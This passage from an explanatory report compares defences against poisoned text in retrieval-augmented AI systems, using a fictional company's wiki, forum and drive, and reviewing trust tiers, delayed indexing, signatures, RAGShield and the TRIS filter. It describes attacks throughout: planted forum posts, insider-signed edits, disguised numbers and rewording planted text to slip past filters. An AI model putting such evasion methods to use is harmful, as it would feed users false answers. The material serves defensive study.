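| Review before indexing | Yes | No | Not among the six properties |
| When deleted text leaves | No | No | No |
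| How often the system retrieves a source | Through retrieval logs | No | No |
| What the assistant can do | In a separate entry | No | Yes or no |

None of the three covers the cost of an identity or the delay in deletion, and accounting for the delay alone moved Tallowby's forum five places in the ranking. The meta-model is still useful for a first look at a whole system, and OWASP's entry is still useful for the logs.

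### Trust tiers

Once a team has ranked its sources, it can treat text from some of them with more caution. tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026) recommends at least three tiers of trust. The top tier holds reviewed content from authorised staff and official systems, and the assistant can retrieve it without further safeguards.

Tallowby's wiki would qualify for the top tier if the engineers looked only at who edits it. A safer rule uses the diagram: a system's tier can be no higher than that of any system that copies text into it, unless a person checks the text on the way. If staff are tier 3, partners tier 2 and the public tier 1, then

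tier of the wiki = min(staff editors, ticket system) = min(3, 1) = 1

The rule is strict, because one automatic summary page lowers the whole wiki to the public tier. Tallowby could avoid that by labeling each passage by author, as the section on loaders describes, or by having an employee check the summary every Friday.

A retriever can use the tiers as weights. If it multiplies the similarity score of public text by 0.9, the forum reply in the licence-key example falls from 0.97 to 0.87, below the manual page's 0.96. The model then gets the manual page instead of the forum's working fix if the system retrieves one chunk, but it still gets both if the system retrieves two. A modest weight therefore matters only when staff have written something nearly as relevant, and it does little for an obscure error that only customers have described.

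*TriShieldRAG* combines such a weight with checks at ingestion and when the model answers. Its retrieval and answering checks recover the correct answer only when planted texts are a minority of those retrieved, so if the system retrieves five chunks, three planted posts are enough to defeat them.

A firm rule, such as the one suggested earlier that keeps public text out of answers about deleting data, can do more than a weight. Dropping all public posts would go too far, because some fixes have been posted only by customers. Tallowby could give up its reviews more easily.

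### Holding new text back

Teams can also reduce the danger by holding back new text until it passes a check. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu and colleagues tested a compromise for stores that must make new text available immediately. A new item is retrievable at once, but if it hasn't passed a check within a set time, the system hides it until it passes. The timer runs separately from the checker, so a backlog of unchecked items can't delay the timer.

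This limits how long unchecked text stays visible:

time visible unchecked ≤ deadline + time the system takes to hide the item

In one database setup, hiding took about 0.43 seconds or less in 95% of cases, so a one-second deadline could mean 1.43 seconds of exposure.

The researchers filled a store with 600 old newsgroup posts and added six planted passages. They counted how often searches returned a planted passage while the checker was overloaded:

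| Policy | Planted passages returned (median) | When clean text first became retrievable |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49 | At once |
| Show at once, check later, no deadline | 34 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Show at once, hide after one second unless checked | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Check first, then show | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |

When the checker kept up with new items, the deadline made no difference, and both policies that showed text immediately returned three planted passages. When the checker was overloaded, the deadline also hid clean text. All six clean items the researchers followed disappeared before the checker reached them. Five came back, typically after about five seconds, and the sixth was still missing when the test ended.

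Tallowby should check first, since its ingestion runs only once a night. The compromise suits a store where seconds matter, such as one that follows breaking news.

Both policies depend on the checker, and the one in this study was poor at recognising unfamiliar attacks. It caught 125 of 128 planted passages of the kind the researchers had tuned it for, but only 4 of 64 of another kind. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean items. Planted passages that it approved stayed in the store. The study measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed.

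Tallowby could wait 48 hours before indexing a new or edited forum post, then confirm that the post is still there and unchanged. The false thread that appeared at 1:45 and vanished at 2:30 would never enter the store, even if the attacker repeated it every night. To get a post indexed, an attacker would have to leave it up for two days, giving moderators and customers time to object. The drawback is that the index would lag behind the forum. After an upgrade, customers would wait two days for the forum's fix, just when most of them need it, unless a support worker could release a good post early.

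Some planted text will get through, so the store also needs a way to remove it. Xu and colleagues record the document, source, version and ingestion batch of every chunk so that an operator can hide everything connected with a bad item. In their test, hiding a whole source removed all the planted text but also hid clean text, a collateral loss of about 83%. Hiding one batch reduced that loss to 43%. Hiding only the planted items reduced it to zero, but that requires identifying every one of them first.

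A hidden item still exists, possibly in a backup, and restoring that backup could put the item back into use unless the system also keeps a list of what it has removed.

### Signed documents and the insider

A digital signature lets a system check where a file came from during ingestion. The sender's program computes a code from the file and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for government documents that refuses any document without a valid signature, so it would reject a file that a stranger slipped into a folder.

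Patil also proves that signatures do nothing against an insider who holds a valid key:

attack success with signatures = attack success with no defence

The proof is short. The insider changes a number and signs the changed document, and the signature is valid because the key is.

An outsider can sometimes get the same advantage without stealing a key. If Tallowby's wiki signed every page it exported, it would also sign the Friday summary, including whatever strangers had written in their tickets. Readers could correctly trace the page to the wiki but wrongly assume that staff had written the strangers' claims. Signatures work better for the shared drive, where contractors known to Tallowby send whole files.

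Comparing embeddings doesn't catch the insider either. Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, and the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9998. An embedding mostly reflects a passage's topic and the fact that it contains a number, so the change makes almost no difference to a filter that looks for unusual embeddings.

RAGShield therefore checks the numbers directly:

1. It finds each dollar amount and percentage in a new document.
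2. It works out what the number refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single person.
3. It compares the number with the same figure in other documents.
4. It flags any change outside the months when the agency normally updates that figure.

Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from US tax publications, with 430 altered figures. It caught all of them, while an embedding-based filter missed 351. The checks took about 7 milliseconds per document and 8 per question.

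RAGShield's perfect score comes from a favourable test. Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, so RAGShield always had something to compare. Only 86 of the 199 distinct figures in the collection appeared that often. A change to any of the other 57% might go unnoticed unless it came at the wrong time of year. Patil also tried seven ways of disguising a number, such as spelling it out in words. Three of them worked, and overall detection fell to 69%.

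The false-alarm test was also easy. It used 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures, so it couldn't show how often RAGShield would block an honest correction.

The method could work for Tallowby's price lists and tax rates, but someone would have to write rules to recognise them. Patil needed 120 patterns for tax documents, and with the first 45, RAGShield could identify what a number referred to only 40.5% of the time. No such rule would catch the claim about backups, because it contains no number.

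### Filtering what the system retrieves

A team can also leave the store alone and filter the chunks after retrieval. This is attractive because one filter covers every source, including any that the diagram missed. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, built a filter with three checks:

- The grouping check gives the retrieved passages new embeddings from a different model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
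- The wording check discards a passage whose opening words closely match the question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do.
- The knowledge check has a language model answer the question from memory, then discards passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they appear to report a genuine update.

The researchers recommend running the grouping and wording checks on every question, and the knowledge check only when the first two disagree. In their tests, they planted five PoisonedRAG texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, retrieved 50 passages at a time and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer.

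| | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the filter | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with the filter | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers with no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct answers under attack, without the filter | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, with the filter | 74% | 58% | 76% |

The filter restored nearly all the lost accuracy on NQ and most of it on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several documents, the filtered system's accuracy was still 16 percentage points lower than with no attack.

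Nearly all the protection came from the wording check, which alone reduced attack success on NQ to 4%. An attacker can avoid this check by rewording the question at the start of the planted text. Rewording hardly affected retrieval, as the system still retrieved 4.97 of the 5 planted texts on average. With the reworded texts, attack success on NQ rose to 32% when the grouping and wording checks were both used, compared with 45% when there was no filter.

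Running the knowledge check on every question cut the 32% to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds to each question, while the other two checks and the answer itself took about a third of a second in total. Few customers would wait that long for a chatbot, though an accounts clerk might accept the delay before paying a bill.

The number of retrieved passages matters even more. With five, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time despite the filter, because five passages are too few to sort into meaningful groups. The filter became reliable at ten. A company that retrieves five passages, as in several of the earlier experiments, would have to at least double that number before installing the filter, and pay for the model to read the extra text.

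The knowledge check also depends on the model's training data. When the researchers tried it on ten questions about events after that training, it abstained on all ten, which was right because it removed no legitimate passages. But on questions about Tallowby's latest upgrade, the company would have only the grouping and wording checks, and about a third of the reworded attacks on NQ got past those two.
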